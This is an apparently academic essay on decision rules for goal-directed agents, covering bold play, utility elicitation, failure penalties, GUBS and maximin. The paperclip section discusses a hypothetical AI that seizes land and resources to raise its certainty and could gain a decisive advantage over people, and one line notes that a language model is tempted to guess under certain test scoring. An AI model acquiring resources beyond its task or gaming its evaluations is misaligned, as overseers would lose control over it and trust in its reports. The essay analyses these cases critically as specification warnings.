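For this wheel r = 20/18. With k = 100 and n = 200 the formula gives about 0.00003, or one chance in some 37,600. The same formula works for larger bets if the money is counted in units of the bet:

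| Size of each bet | Chance of reaching 200 dollars | Average money at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dollars | 0.474 | 94.74 dollars |
| 50 dollars | 0.448 | 89.50 dollars |
| 25 dollars | 0.396 | 79.23 dollars |
| 10 dollars | 0.259 | 51.71 dollars |
| 5 dollars | 0.108 | 21.68 dollars |
| 1 dollar | 0.00003 | about half a cent |

The gambler loses about 5 cents on average for every dollar bet. A single large bet stakes 100 dollars, while one-dollar bets stake a total of about 1,900 dollars on average before the game ends. Random Services shows that bold play is optimal whenever the chance of winning a bet is 1/2 or less. If the chance were 20/38, small bets would be better. The gambler would then reach 200 dollars with probability 0.99997 by betting one dollar at a time, compared with 0.526 by making a single large bet.

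So bold play is the best way to try to reach 200 dollars, but the gambler can also walk away with 100. A probability-maximiser never does, because walking away has no chance of reaching the target and so counts as the same failure as losing everything. Let having 200 dollars be worth 1, having nothing 0, and having 100 dollars v. Keeping the money is better than the single bet if v is above 0.474. If each dollar is worth the same to the gambler, v is 0.5 and keeping the money is better. Most people would put v higher, since the first 100 dollars pay for more urgent things than the second. But a gambler who owes a violent creditor 200 dollars tonight, and for whom 100 dollars would change nothing, has a v near 0 and should bet.

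A probability-maximiser accepts a greater risk of ruin as the target moves further away. Reaching 400 dollars by bold play takes two wins in a row, which has a probability of 0.224, so the gambler is ruined more than three times in four. Reaching 102,400 dollars takes ten wins in a row, which has a probability of about 1 in 1,760. A probability-maximiser still bets the whole 100 dollars, because any chance of reaching the target is better than none. A goal that is out of reach by ordinary means can therefore make a sensible-looking agent reckless. A language model has a similar reason to guess if a test gives "I don't know" the same mark as a wrong answer (see the section on rewards).

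### A finite goal with no stopping point

The traveller's problem ends when the plane leaves, and the gambler's ends when the money reaches 200 or 0. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in his book *Superintelligence* that an agent may have no such stopping point, even if its goal is modest.

His target is a natural suggestion about safety. If it is dangerous to tell a very capable machine to make as many paperclips as possible, one could tell it to make a million and stop. John Danaher, who discusses the argument in an essay for IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, quotes Bostrom's reply. In outline it goes like this:

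1. The agent has made a million paperclips, as far as it can tell.
2. Whether there really are a million is a question of fact, and the agent's evidence comes from sensors and memories that could be wrong. A sensible agent therefore never gives the possibility of failure a probability of exactly zero.
3. By making some more paperclips, or by counting again, the agent can make that probability a little smaller.
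4. Nothing else has any value for the agent, so continuing is always better than stopping.

Bostrom then imagines the agent building a huge computer to check whether it might have failed in some obscure way. The conclusion doesn't depend on the number of paperclips. *Superintelligence 12*, a post from an online reading group on the book, gives the same argument for an agent that only has to make ten paperclips.

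Suppose that after the first count the probability of a mistake is one in a million, and that each further count cuts it to a tenth of its previous value. The second count then raises the probability of success by 0.0000009, and each later count adds a tenth as much as the one before. The gains never reach zero, so a probability-maximiser counts for ever. If each count instead carries a penalty of one billionth, on a scale where success is worth 1, the agent makes three further counts and stops, because a fourth would gain only 0.9 billionths. Even this tiny penalty ends the process, so the argument relies heavily on the penalty being exactly zero.

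This is a good reply, but the penalty has to cover the things people care about. If the designer penalises the agent for using electricity but not land, the agent may find a way of checking that uses little electricity and a great deal of land. An agent whose utility function contains only paperclips also lacks a person's reason to stop counting them, which is having other things to do.

Step 2 is hard to dispute. A program that stored its probability of success as an ordinary floating-point number would round it to 1 after about sixteen nines and stop, but only because of the number format. A program that stored the probability of failure instead could keep going.

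Step 3 is weaker than it looks. Counting the paperclips raises the chance of success only if the agent can make up any shortfall it finds, and only if the extra activity removes more risk to the goal than it adds. An agent that started taking over land for its computers might provoke people into switching it off and scrapping the paperclips, which is surely more likely than a mistake that has survived a dozen counts. Bostrom would answer that he is considering an agent with a decisive advantage over everybody else, which has no reason to fear such a reaction. That advantage is a large, separate assumption, and in Danaher's reconstruction it comes from the claim that the first superintelligent machine could gain one.

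A deadline also weakens step 3. If the goal is to have a million paperclips on the shelf at midnight, nothing the agent does after midnight can change whether it succeeded, so it has no reason to continue. *Superintelligence 12* lists short time horizons, goals that take few resources to fulfil, and risk-averse preferences among the features that would make large investments less attractive to an agent. But a deadline doesn't limit what the agent does before midnight, and a fast and powerful agent might do a lot by then.

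Another suggestion is that the agent should satisfice, or accept any result that is good enough. Danaher distinguishes two versions. In the first, the designer asks for a range, such as 800,000 to 1.5 million paperclips. Bostrom's argument applies unchanged, since the agent can never be quite sure that the number is in the range. In the second, the designer asks for a probability, so that the agent may stop once it is 95% sure of success. Bostrom replies that the agent might reach 95% in a way that people would not find natural.

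The second version removes the agent's reason to go on for ever, because it gains nothing from raising the probability above 95%. But the threshold only permits the agent to stop. A plan that makes the paperclips and halts passes the test, but so does one that first covers a continent with computers. The designer needs another rule to choose between them, such as taking the plan that uses the fewest resources among those at least 95% likely to work, and that again requires a good measure of resource use. Danaher says that he doesn't know what to make of the exchange. He notes that Bostrom regards the risk as significant however far-fetched the possibilities seem, and that it is hard to say what standard of plausibility to apply to such a machine.

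Readers of the reading-group post also proposed limiting the agent's energy use, its computing time, or the area in which it may act. One argued that the agent could simply be told to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without disturbing the world, since a machine that understands "make ten paperclips" should understand the rest too. That doesn't seem to follow, because a program can count paperclips with a camera, but it is much less clear what it should measure to tell whether it has disturbed the world.

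The post also quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who objects that stories about dangerous machines project a domineering male psychology onto intelligence. In his view, being smart is not the same as wanting something, so an intelligent machine need not want to take over anything. Bostrom can agree, because his paperclip agent has no wish to dominate anybody and acquires resources only because they raise the probability of reaching its goal. To disagree with Bostrom, Pinker would have to argue that nobody will build an agent that maximises a single probability and has the power to act on it.

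The argument doesn't settle this last point, because it describes what a certain kind of agent would do and gives no evidence that a given machine is of that kind. It is more useful as a warning about specifications, which applies even if the agent isn't superintelligent. A warehouse robot with the goal "be as sure as possible that the shelf holds 50 boxes" would count the boxes all night, because its designer limited the number of boxes but not the effort of checking them.

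### When only two results matter

In some situations, such as Wellman and Doyle's example of chess, all successes are equally good and all failures equally bad. A player who delivers checkmate while a queen down wins just as much as one who wins comfortably. A position halfway through the game should therefore be judged by the probability of winning from it, a point for which they cite I. J. Good. The pieces matter only as far as they affect that probability.

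They add that even in chess this is an approximation, because games can end in a draw and may belong to a match or a tournament. Suppose a player in the last game of a match can choose between a quiet opening, with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 of a win, a draw and a loss, and a sharp one, with probabilities 0.45, 0.1 and 0.45. With one point for a win and half a point for a draw, both openings average half a point. If a draw is enough to win the match, the quiet opening succeeds with probability 0.9 and the sharp one with 0.55. If the player needs a win, these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.45. Maximising the probability of success is right in both cases, provided success means winning the match. A player who always maximised the chance of winning the current game would choose the sharp opening even when a draw was enough.

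Suppose that a bill needs 51 votes and has 48. One amendment would certainly add 2 votes, so the bill would fail with 50. A more controversial amendment would either add 5 votes or lose 5, with equal chances. It would leave the bill with only 48 votes on average, but the bill would pass half the time. If all that matters is whether the bill passes, its sponsors should choose the second amendment, just as the gambler with the violent creditor should play boldly. If a heavy defeat would stop them from trying again next year, the failures are no longer equally bad and the answer may change.

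Whether a real case is like this is a matter of its details. A designer can check the following:

1. Take the best and the worst success that the available policies could produce. If anybody would pay, wait or take a risk to get the better one, successes are not equal.
2. Do the same with the failures, and count the result of not trying at all as one of them. For the gambler, this is the 100 dollars.
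3. Move the line between success and failure a little. If the choice of policy changes, something real should happen at that line, like the doors closing at the exam.
4. Work out what the last small increase in probability costs, as with the night at the airport, and what would stop the agent from buying the next one.
5. Look for consequences that outlast the goal or fall on other people, such as the rest of the match.

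A difference in value that turns up in this way doesn't always change the decision. The result of Haddawy and Hanks is about all possible plans, and a designer has to choose only among the plans that exist. Put the best success at 1 and the worst failure at 0, and let s be the value of the worst success and f the value of the best failure. A plan that succeeds with probability p has an expected utility of at least p × s. A plan that succeeds with probability q has an expected utility of at most q + (1 − q) × f. So the first plan is certainly better if

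p × s > q + (1 − q) × f

Haddawy and Hanks derive a condition of this type for goals with deadlines. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, every success is worth at least s = 0.9 and every failure at most f = 0.1. A plan with a 95% chance of success is then worth at least 0.855, and a plan with an 80% chance is worth at most 0.82, so the designer can choose the first plan without examining the individual outcomes. But a plan with a 90% chance could be worth up to 0.91, so to compare it with the first plan, the designer has to find out what the individual outcomes are worth.

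## Putting values on success, cost and different failures

When rough bounds do not settle a choice, the designer has to put a number on each outcome. *Simple Decisions*, a chapter of a 2022 textbook by Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray, gives the example of deciding whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. Treatment scores −1 whether or not the patient is ill. Leaving an ill patient untreated scores −10, and leaving a healthy one untreated scores 0. If the patient is ill with probability p, not treating scores −10 × p on average, so treatment is better whenever p is above 0.1.

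A doctor whose sole aim was to be right as often as possible would treat only patients with p above 0.5. At p = 0.3 this doctor would send the patient home, which loses 3 points on average, compared with 1 for treating.

### From outcomes to numbers

With more outcomes, the designer can work through these steps:

1. List the outcomes, with a separate entry for each kind of failure.
2. Pick two of them as reference points and give them fixed values.
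3. Find the value of every other outcome by asking which gamble between the two reference outcomes the designer would accept in exchange for it.
4. Work out the expected utility of each policy and the break-even point at which the best choice changes.
5. Vary the values and the probabilities, and see whether the choice changes.

For a delivery robot, the list might contain "delivered", "delivered late", "parcel lost", "robot broken" and "person injured". Two outcomes can share an entry if nobody prefers one to the other.

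The reference values are arbitrary. *Simple Decisions* compares utilities to temperatures, which can be measured in Celsius, Fahrenheit or Kelvin. Doubling every utility or adding 50 to each leaves all choices unchanged, so "twice as bad" means nothing until the designer has decided which outcome counts as zero.

The gamble in step 3, which also defined utility in the first section, is called the standard gamble. It goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published their theory of utility in 1944. *Simple Decisions* applies it to a system that warns pilots of a possible collision. The best outcome, no alert and no collision, has a utility of 1, and the worst, an alert followed by a collision anyway, has a utility of 0. The utility of a needless alert is the probability of the best outcome at which the designer is indifferent between the alert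 and the gamble. A designer who answers 0.9999 would accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of a collision to spare a crew one needless alert. A designer who finds that risk too high would need to give a higher number.

Few people can name p straight away. It is easier to offer them a particular gamble and make it better or worse, depending on their answer, until they can no longer choose.

Averaging such numbers is legitimate only under certain assumptions, which Poole and Mackworth list in their textbook, *Foundations of Computational Agents*. The agent can compare any two outcomes, and if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. It prefers a higher chance of the better outcome, and it cares about the final outcomes and their probabilities but not about the thrill of gambling. It doesn't mind swapping outcomes it considers equally good. Any outcome ranked between two others is worth the same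 as some gamble between them, an assumption called continuity. Anyone who rejects expected utility has to reject at least one of these assumptions.

A designer who skips the questions and uses money instead can underrate large losses. *Simple Decisions* mentions a system for managing wildfires, where a designer could add up the damage to property and the cost of fighting the fire. But an agent that minimises average monetary cost would turn down most insurance, because premiums generally exceed the average payout. Most people do buy insurance, because losing a house is more than a thousand times as bad as losing a thousandth of its price.

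### A usually good action against a usually mediocre one

*Planning with Uncertainty* gives no numbers for its choice between a usually good but occasionally disastrous action and a usually mediocre one. Suppose the probabilities are these:

| | Good | Mediocre | Disastrous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Action B | 0.30 | 0.699 | 0.001 |

Whether A or B is more likely to succeed depends on which outcomes count as success. If only the good outcome counts, A's probability of success is 0.99 and B's is 0.30. If the mediocre outcome also counts, B's is 0.999 and A's is still 0.99.

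Let doing nothing be worth 0 and the good outcome 1. Suppose the designer would exchange the mediocre outcome for a gamble with a 0.6 chance of the good outcome and a 0.4 chance of nothing, so that it is worth 0.6. The disaster is worth −D, where D is still unknown. Then

EU(A) = 0.99 − 0.01 × D

EU(B) = 0.30 + 0.699 × 0.6 − 0.001 × D = 0.7194 − 0.001 × D

B is better if 0.009 × D > 0.2706, which means D > 30.07. The disaster must therefore be more than about 30 times as bad as the good outcome is good.

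The designer can use this result without knowing D exactly. They only need to decide whether they would rather do nothing or take a gamble with 30 chances in 31 of the good outcome and 1 chance in 31 of the disaster. Anyone who would rather do nothing has a D above 30 and should choose B. Most people would probably rather do nothing if the bad outcome is serious enough to be called a disaster.

If D is above 719, B's expected utility is negative and doing nothing is better than either action. A designer who would accept a one in a thousand chance of the disaster to get the good outcome has a D of at most 999. That could be above or below 719, so the designer may still not know whether B is better than doing nothing.

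The break-even point between A and B moves when the inputs change:

| Change | B is better than A if D is above |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| Mediocre outcome worth 0.8 | 15 |
| Mediocre outcome worth 0.4 | 46 |
| A disastrous with probability 0.02, otherwise good | 14 |
| A disastrous with probability 0.002, otherwise good | 279 |

Suppose the designer thinks D is about 100. Then the value of the mediocre outcome hardly matters, because even if it were 0, the break-even point would be only 77. The accident rate of A matters a great deal, since A is the better choice if the true rate is 0.002. The designer would do better to work on estimating that rate than on refining the value of the mediocre outcome.

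The choice of reference points also matters. If the designer had put the disaster at 0 and the good outcome at 1, and D were 1,000, doing nothing would be worth 0.9990 and the mediocre outcome 0.9996. Nobody can reliably tell such close probabilities apart by introspection. The designer can avoid this problem by comparing ordinary outcomes with each other and comparing the disaster only with doing nothing.

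### Unreliable answers

The standard gamble compares something certain with something uncertain, and people's answers to such questions are often inconsistent. *Foundations of Computational Agents* discusses the best-known example, which Maurice Allais presented in 1953. It consists of two choices:

- a million dollars for certain, or a gamble with a 0.10 chance of five million, a 0.89 chance of one million and a 0.01 chance of nothing
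- a 0.11 chance of one million, or a 0.10 chance of five million

Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of five million in the second. No utilities fit both answers, because the first requires 0.11 × u(1 million) to be greater than 0.10 × u(5 million) + 0.01 × u(0), and the second requires the reverse. People seem to give extra weight to certainty, so a designer who relies on the standard gamble may overestimate the value of the outcome offered as certain. Asking people to choose between two gambles reduces this bias.

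The wording of a question also affects how people value outcomes. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told people about a disease that would kill 600, and 72% preferred a programme that would save 200 people to one that would save either everybody or nobody. When the same choice was described in terms of deaths, with 400 people dying under the first programme, only 22% preferred it. A designer can ask about a failure both as a loss and as a missed gain, and should worry if the answers differ.

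*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) points out that there are often too many outcomes to ask about each one. The usual shortcut is to value each feature of an outcome separately and add up the results, which works only if the features don't interact. *Foundations of Computational Agents* gives the example of a traveller who values a flight and a hotel together at 100, neither at 20, a hotel alone at 10 and a flight alone at 0. Starting from nothing, adding only the flight loses 20 points and adding only the hotel loses 10, but adding both gains 80. A planner that summed the separate effects would calculate a loss of 30 and book neither.

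Somebody also has to decide whose values to use. The same textbook notes that a diagnostic program sold to a doctor could reflect the values of the patient, the doctor, the company, society or whoever pays. These parties may agree about the probabilities and still disagree about the treatment.

### Thresholds and penalties

Designers of planning programs rarely ask for a utility for every outcome. They mostly use a simpler rule that requires setting only one number, or none.

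One such number is the required probability of success. *An Algorithm for Probabilistic Planning* (Kushmerick, Hanks and Weld, 1994) describes Buridan, a program that searches for a plan whose probability of success reaches a threshold chosen by the user. In the paper's example, a robot has to pick up a block. Its gripper is dry with probability 0.7, and picking up the block works with probability 0.95 if the gripper is dry and 0.5 if it is wet. Trying without drying the gripper first therefore succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.815. If the threshold is 0.9, that isn't enough, so Buridan adds a step that dries a wet gripper with probability 0.8. This raises the chance of success to 0.923. Buridan stops there because the plan meets the threshold, even though drying the gripper twice would raise the chance to about 0.945.

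A threshold would also have spared the traveller a night at the airport. But, as with the paperclips, an extravagant plan can meet the threshold as easily as a modest one, and the program rejects a plan with a 0.899 chance of success however few resources it needs.

Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, addresses the first of these defects by seeking the policy with the lowest expected cost among those that keep the probability of failure within a limit. The best policy may choose between plans at random. Suppose the limit is 5%, a careful plan fails 2% of the time and costs 10, and a quick plan fails 10% of the time and costs 2. An agent that picks the quick plan with probability 0.375, and the careful plan otherwise, fails exactly 5% of the time and has an expected cost of 7. It stays within the limit overall, but knowingly takes twice the permitted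 risk whenever it picks the quick plan.

Another approach is to put a price D on failure and minimise the average total cost. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of someone who remembers only on the day that they have an expensive ticket for a concert in another city. A private jet would almost certainly arrive in time. A regular airline is much cheaper, but the passenger may miss the connection. Suppose the airline costs 200 dollars and fails with probability 0.3, the jet costs 10,000 dollars and fails with probability 0.01, and missing the concert is as bad as losing 300 dollars, so D is 300. The average cost is 200 + 0.3 × 300 = 290 dollars by airline and 10,003 dollars by jet. Staying at home costs 300 dollars, so the airline is slightly better. The jet becomes the best choice only if D is above about 33,800 dollars.

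Kolobov and colleagues first equate D with the ticket price. That money is gone whatever happens, so D should strictly be the value of hearing the concert. They come close to this later, when they describe giving up as missing the pleasure of the performance.

Their rule needs the option of giving up. Without it, an agent with a slim chance of success could count as worse off than one with no chance at all. Suppose D is 100 and the agent's only remaining action costs 1.01 and succeeds with probability 0.01. The average cost of going on is 1.01 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.01, slightly more than the cost of a dead end. Raising D doesn't help, because a similar case exists for any higher D. Kolobov and colleagues let the agent quit at a cost of D whenever the average cost of going on is at least D.

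A penalty controls the chance of success only indirectly. In another of their examples, one action costs 1 and succeeds half the time, and another costs 3 and always succeeds. With a failure penalty of D = 4, both cost 3 on average, so the rule ranks them equally despite their different chances of success. A large enough D always produces the policy with the highest chance of success, but they know of no principled way to find it in advance. In their tests on 21 benchmark problems, an educated guess of 500 was always high enough.

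### Putting success first

If every policy may fail and failure has infinite cost, average cost cannot rank the policies, as with the robot in the yard. Kolobov and colleagues instead propose a lexicographic rule that first maximises the chance of success, then chooses, among the policies that achieve that maximum, the one whose successful runs have the lowest average cost.

Teichteil-Königsbuch (2012), in *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems*, proposed the same lexicographic rule without setting a penalty for failure. In his example, two policies reach the goal with probability 0.95, at average costs of 1.1 and 2.1. A third reaches it with probability 0.05 but has an average cost of -0.9, because some of its actions earn money. Minimising average cost selects the third policy, although it nearly always fails. The lexicographic rule selects the first because it has the lower average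 cost of the two policies most likely to reach the goal.

Both versions leave out the cost of failures. If two rescue plans succeed equally often and cost the same when they succeed, the rule ranks them equally, even if one loses a helicopter whenever it fails. Otsubo mentions a later variant that also counts the costs incurred on the way to a dead end.

Kolobov and colleagues' main example, climbing Mount Everest, has a more serious problem. They treat maximising the chance of reaching the summit as the same thing as minimising the chance of a fatal accident, which is true only if every climber who misses the summit dies. Suppose a team is close to the top when the weather turns. Going on gives the team a 0.9 probability of reaching the summit and a 0.1 probability of dying, while turning back gives it a 0.01 probability of dying. Under the lexicographic rule, the team goes on, because it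 has no chance of reaching the summit if it turns back. Under a rule that put survival first, it would turn back.

Discounting instead avoids infinite costs by multiplying each cost by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step that passes before the agent incurs it. A broken robot that costs 1 per step for ever then costs 1/(1 − γ) in total, which is 100 if γ is 0.99 and 1,000 if γ is 0.999. By choosing γ, the designer has therefore set the cost of a dead end, perhaps without noticing. Later breakdowns also count for less. With γ = 0.99, a breakdown a hundred steps from now costs only about 37 instead of 100, so the agent has a reason to delay disasters but less reason to prevent them.

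### A fixed value for the goal

Freire and Delgado (2017), in *GUBS*, show that the lexicographic rule can demand an arbitrarily large extra cost for an arbitrarily small gain in the chance of success. They also show that no penalty and no discount factor is large enough for all problems: whichever the designer picks, there is some problem in which it selects a policy with a lower chance of success. Their own criterion, GUBS (short for "goals with utility-based semantics"), gives each run the utility

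U = u(C) + K if the run reaches the goal, and U = u(C) if it does not

Here C is the total cost of the run, u is a bounded function that falls as C rises, and K is a fixed value for reaching the goal. The agent maximises the average of U.

If K is larger than the distance between the two bounds, any success is better than any failure, whatever they cost. Freire and Delgado regard this as the meaning of a goal. Wellman and Doyle make a weaker claim, under which success is better than failure only when everything else is equal. Freire and Delgado's view conflicts with the concert example, where someone who hires a private jet for 10,000 dollars succeeds but would have been better off staying at home.

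Their test problem is a river with a waterfall at one end and a bridge at the other. An agent on one bank, close to the waterfall, must cross to the other. Walking round by the bridge takes 201 moves and is completely safe. Swimming is shorter, but at each stroke the current may carry the agent towards the waterfall. Walking upstream before swimming lowers the risk.

Take three plans, with invented numbers for the two that involve swimming:

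| Plan | Chance of success | Cost in moves |
|---|---|---|
| Swim at once | 0.7 | 8 |
| Walk upstream, then swim | 0.97 | 30 |
| Bridge | 1 | 201 |

The next table shows the settings at which each rule selects each plan. The GUBS entries use the function from Freire and Delgado's tests, u(C) = e^(−0.1 × C), which lies between 0 and 1. A swimmer who goes over the waterfall incurs the cost of the plan plus D under the penalty rule, and a cost of one unit per move forever under discounting and GUBS.

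| Rule | Swim at once | Walk, then swim | Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest plan that reaches a threshold | Threshold up to 0.7 | 0.7 to 0.97 | Above 0.97 |
| Penalty D | 11 to 81 (below 11, give up) | 81 to 5,700 | Above 5,700 |
| Discount factor γ | Below 0.985 | 0.985 to 0.9998 | Above 0.9998 |
| GUBS with goal value K | Below 0.99 | 0.99 to 1.61 | Above 1.61 |
| Lexicographic | Never | Never | Always |

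Every rule except the lexicographic one can produce any of the three plans, so the designer determines the plan mainly by choosing the rule's setting. The threshold is the easiest setting to interpret. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent never chooses the bridge, even though that setting may look cautious. In this problem, discounting is the same as GUBS with K = 0, because both rank plans by the chance of success multiplied by a number that shrinks with every move.

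In Freire and Delgado's own tests, the current carried the swimmer downstream with probability 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 per stroke. The lexicographic rule would take the bridge in all three rivers. GUBS with K = 1 reached the other side with probability above 0.96 in each. In the two calmer rivers, GUBS, penalties and discounting offered similar trade-offs between cost and success. In the roughest river, GUBS had a lower chance of success than penalties and discounting for the same average cost.

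They explain this by saying that their function u is averse to risk, but it seems to favour risk. A certain cost of 10 has a utility of 0.37, and a coin toss between a cost of 0 and a cost of 20 has an expected utility of 0.57, so an agent with this function prefers to gamble with costs. Their results improved when they replaced 0.1 with smaller numbers, which make the curve straighter.

Since u has a lower bound, it must flatten out at high costs. After 30 moves, further cost counts for only a twentieth of what it did at the start, but K is unchanged. With K = 1, an agent that has just arrived at the river walks upstream and swims, while an agent in the same place that has already made 30 moves takes the bridge. The best policy therefore depends on the cost so far. *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability* notes that such a policy can be too large to store, but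 proves that a finite description exists if u is exponential.

### How much success GUBS can give up

The bounds on u allow a guarantee that holds whatever the problem looks like. Let u lie between 0 and 1. A policy that succeeds with probability P is worth at least K × P. A policy that succeeds with probability Q is worth at most Q × (1 + K), which it attains if its successes cost nothing and its failures cost as much as possible. So the second policy can be preferable only if

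Q / P > K / (1 + K)

With K = 1, the agent gives up at most half of the best available chance of success. With K = 9 it gives up at most a tenth, and with K = 99 at most a hundredth.

In Freire and Delgado's example, one policy succeeds with probability 0.9 and costs 1,000, and another succeeds with probability 0.89 and costs 1. The lexicographic rule selects the first. GUBS also selects the first when K is above 89, whatever the costs, because 0.89/0.9 = 89/90. With a lower K, its choice depends on the costs. Most people would probably want the second policy, and a designer who agrees would need a K no higher than 89.

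Crispino, Freire and Delgado (2024), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for SSPs Under the GUBS Criterion*, apply the guarantee to a traveller who, at 11 am, has to reach the airport by 11 pm. Leaving now succeeds with probability 0.999 and leaving in two hours with probability 0.998, while doing nothing never succeeds. With K = 499, GUBS may select either departure time but never selects doing nothing. With K above 998, it always selects leaving now. According to Crispino and colleagues, only one other criterion in the literature lets the designer fix such a ratio in advance for all problems. Penalties and discounting do not provide this guarantee.

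The guarantee concerns the ratio of two policies' chances of success, which is less reassuring when failures are disasters. Suppose the safest policy fails once in a million runs and a lower-cost one fails once in 200. That ratio is about 0.995, so K = 99 does not rule out the lower-cost policy, although it fails 5,000 times as often.

GUBS also treats all failures of equal cost alike. An agent that stays on the river bank forever and one that goes over the waterfall both fail and accumulate unlimited cost, so both get the lowest possible utility. A designer could replace K with a separate value for each kind of ending, such as 1 for crossing, 0 for staying on the bank and −50 for drowning. But that changes the guarantee, and someone has to find the −50 by asking people which gambles they would accept.

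### Pricing a disaster at infinity

Many people, like the climbers in the Everest example, refuse to put a finite value on a death. But if a death were infinitely bad, A and B would both be infinitely bad, even though A causes ten times as many disasters.

One can restore a ranking by letting D grow ever larger instead of setting it to infinity. The policy with the lowest probability of disaster eventually ranks first, however small its advantage and however poor its other results. An infinite D thus amounts to minimising the probability of disaster and using everything else only to break ties. In the example, the agent does nothing. If doing nothing also carries a risk, the agent looks for whatever carries the least, like the agent that never leaves the upper floors for fear of a car accident.

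Treating an outcome as infinitely bad also violates continuity. If death were infinitely bad, an ordinary evening at home would be better than any gamble with even a tiny chance of death. Yet people accept such gambles when they drive to a restaurant or climb Mount Everest.

They may mean that no sum of money would make them agree to die, which is compatible with a finite utility. Suppose a person values death at 0, their present life at 0.9 and the same life with unlimited wealth at 1. They would refuse any payment for certain death, because 0 is less than 0.9. But they would accept a risk of death of up to 10% for unlimited wealth, and much smaller risks for much smaller benefits.

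Economists use these small risks to calculate the value of a statistical life. If each of 100,000 people would pay 100 dollars to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, together they would pay 10 million dollars to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life in this group is 10 million dollars. The figure describes how people trade money against small risks, and it doesn't imply that any of them would sell their life for that amount.

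A designer can use a monetary value for a death to decide which risks a robot should take. Suppose a shortcut saves a delivery robot two minutes but adds a 1 in 100 million risk of killing somebody. At 10 million dollars per death, the risk costs 10 cents per trip, so the shortcut is worth taking if two minutes are worth more than that. If the price were infinite, the robot would never leave the depot, because every trip carries some risk of killing somebody. The calculation leaves out who bears the risk. The people who pay 100 dollars are protecting themselves, whereas the robot endangers pedestrians who get nothing from a faster delivery, so a designer may reasonably set a higher price.

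### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

Finite penalties can cause a similar problem if they have no upper limit. Suppose action B also carries a one in a trillion chance of a catastrophe 10¹⁵ times as bad as the good outcome is good. This lowers its expected utility by 1,000, which outweighs everything else in the calculation. Yet both figures are guesses, and if each were a hundred times smaller, the reduction would be only 0.1.

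Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that people should ignore sufficiently small probabilities. Most people do this, but the advice is risky for designers of machines that repeat the same action many times. If an agent ignores all probabilities below one in a million, it will ignore a fatal accident that has a one in ten million chance of happening on each trip. Over a million trips, the chance of at least one such accident is nearly 10%. The designer would have to apply the cutoff to the total risk from everything the agent and its copies will ever do, not to the risk from each action.

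Another option is to limit how good or bad an outcome can be, as GUBS does for costs. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024), Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show that having such a limit and not having one both cause problems. In their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. The next ticket gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only a thousandth, so each seems worth making. After 50,000 exchanges, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of getting anything.

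Beckstead and Thomas conclude that any theory has to accept one of three unattractive consequences. It can be reckless and endorse the whole series. It can be timid, so that at some point it rejects a tiny loss of probability however much larger the prize is. Or it can rank each ticket above the one before, but not the last above the first. Such preferences can be circular, and *Foundations of Computational Agents* points out that an agent with circular preferences would pay again and again to end up where it started.

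Timidity seems less sensible when the stakes are deaths than when they are years of life for one person. Suppose a bounded scale puts a million deaths at −0.99 and a billion deaths at −0.9999. The agent would then risk a thousand times as many deaths to make the catastrophe about 2% less likely. It would prefer a 0.001 chance of a billion deaths to a 0.00102 chance of a million, because 0.001 × 0.9999 is slightly less than 0.00102 × 0.99.

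Hayden Wilkinson takes the reckless side in *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022). He holds that a tiny chance of something good enough is better than a certain but modest good, and that denying this leads to stranger results than accepting it. For example, if the total value of the world has an upper limit, the value of saving a life today depends on how much value the world already contains. It could then depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, which nobody can now affect.

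These arguments take the probabilities as given, but a designer can't. If a model assigns a catastrophe a probability of one in a trillion, the chance that the model is wrong is far greater than that. It makes little sense to choose between A and B based on such a figure, or to ignore the catastrophe because the figure is so small. The designer can still calculate how likely the catastrophe would have to be to change the choice. For a loss of 10¹⁵ points, a difference of one in 10¹⁵ in the probability of catastrophe under two policies shifts the comparison by one point, and no test or accident record can detect a difference that small.

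## Planning for the worst case

If nobody can measure a small probability, a designer can leave probabilities out and look only at what could happen. The maximin rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, does this. For each policy, the designer finds the worst outcome the model allows, then chooses the policy whose worst outcome is the least bad. If the outcomes are travel times, for example, the designer chooses the policy with the shortest worst-case time.

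### Turning chance into an opponent

Suppose the commuting employee has an important meeting and must be at work within 60 minutes. Randour and colleagues handle this by replacing chance with an adversary. The employee chooses an action, and the adversary then picks any result that has a positive probability. Ermon, Gomes and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilistic Planning with Non-Linear Utility Functions and Worst-Case Guarantees*, call this a game against nature.

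The computation works backwards from the goal, like the one for a sure guarantee, but it also keeps track of the minutes:

worst(place) = min over actions of [ minutes the action takes + max over possible next places of worst(next place) ]

The employee can leave home in three ways. The walk to the station takes 2 minutes, and presumably so does the walk back, which matches the published totals.

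- By bicycle, the trip takes 45 minutes.
- By car, the adversary chooses heavy traffic, so the trip takes 71 minutes.
- By train, the adversary delays the train every time. The employee does best to give up at once, walk home and cycle, which takes 2 + 2 + 45 = 49 minutes.

The lowest of these is 45, so maximin selects the bicycle. Maximin ignores probabilities, so heavy traffic rules out the car whether it happens one morning in ten or one in a million. To avoid that risk, the employee spends 12 minutes more each morning than the car's average of 33 minutes.

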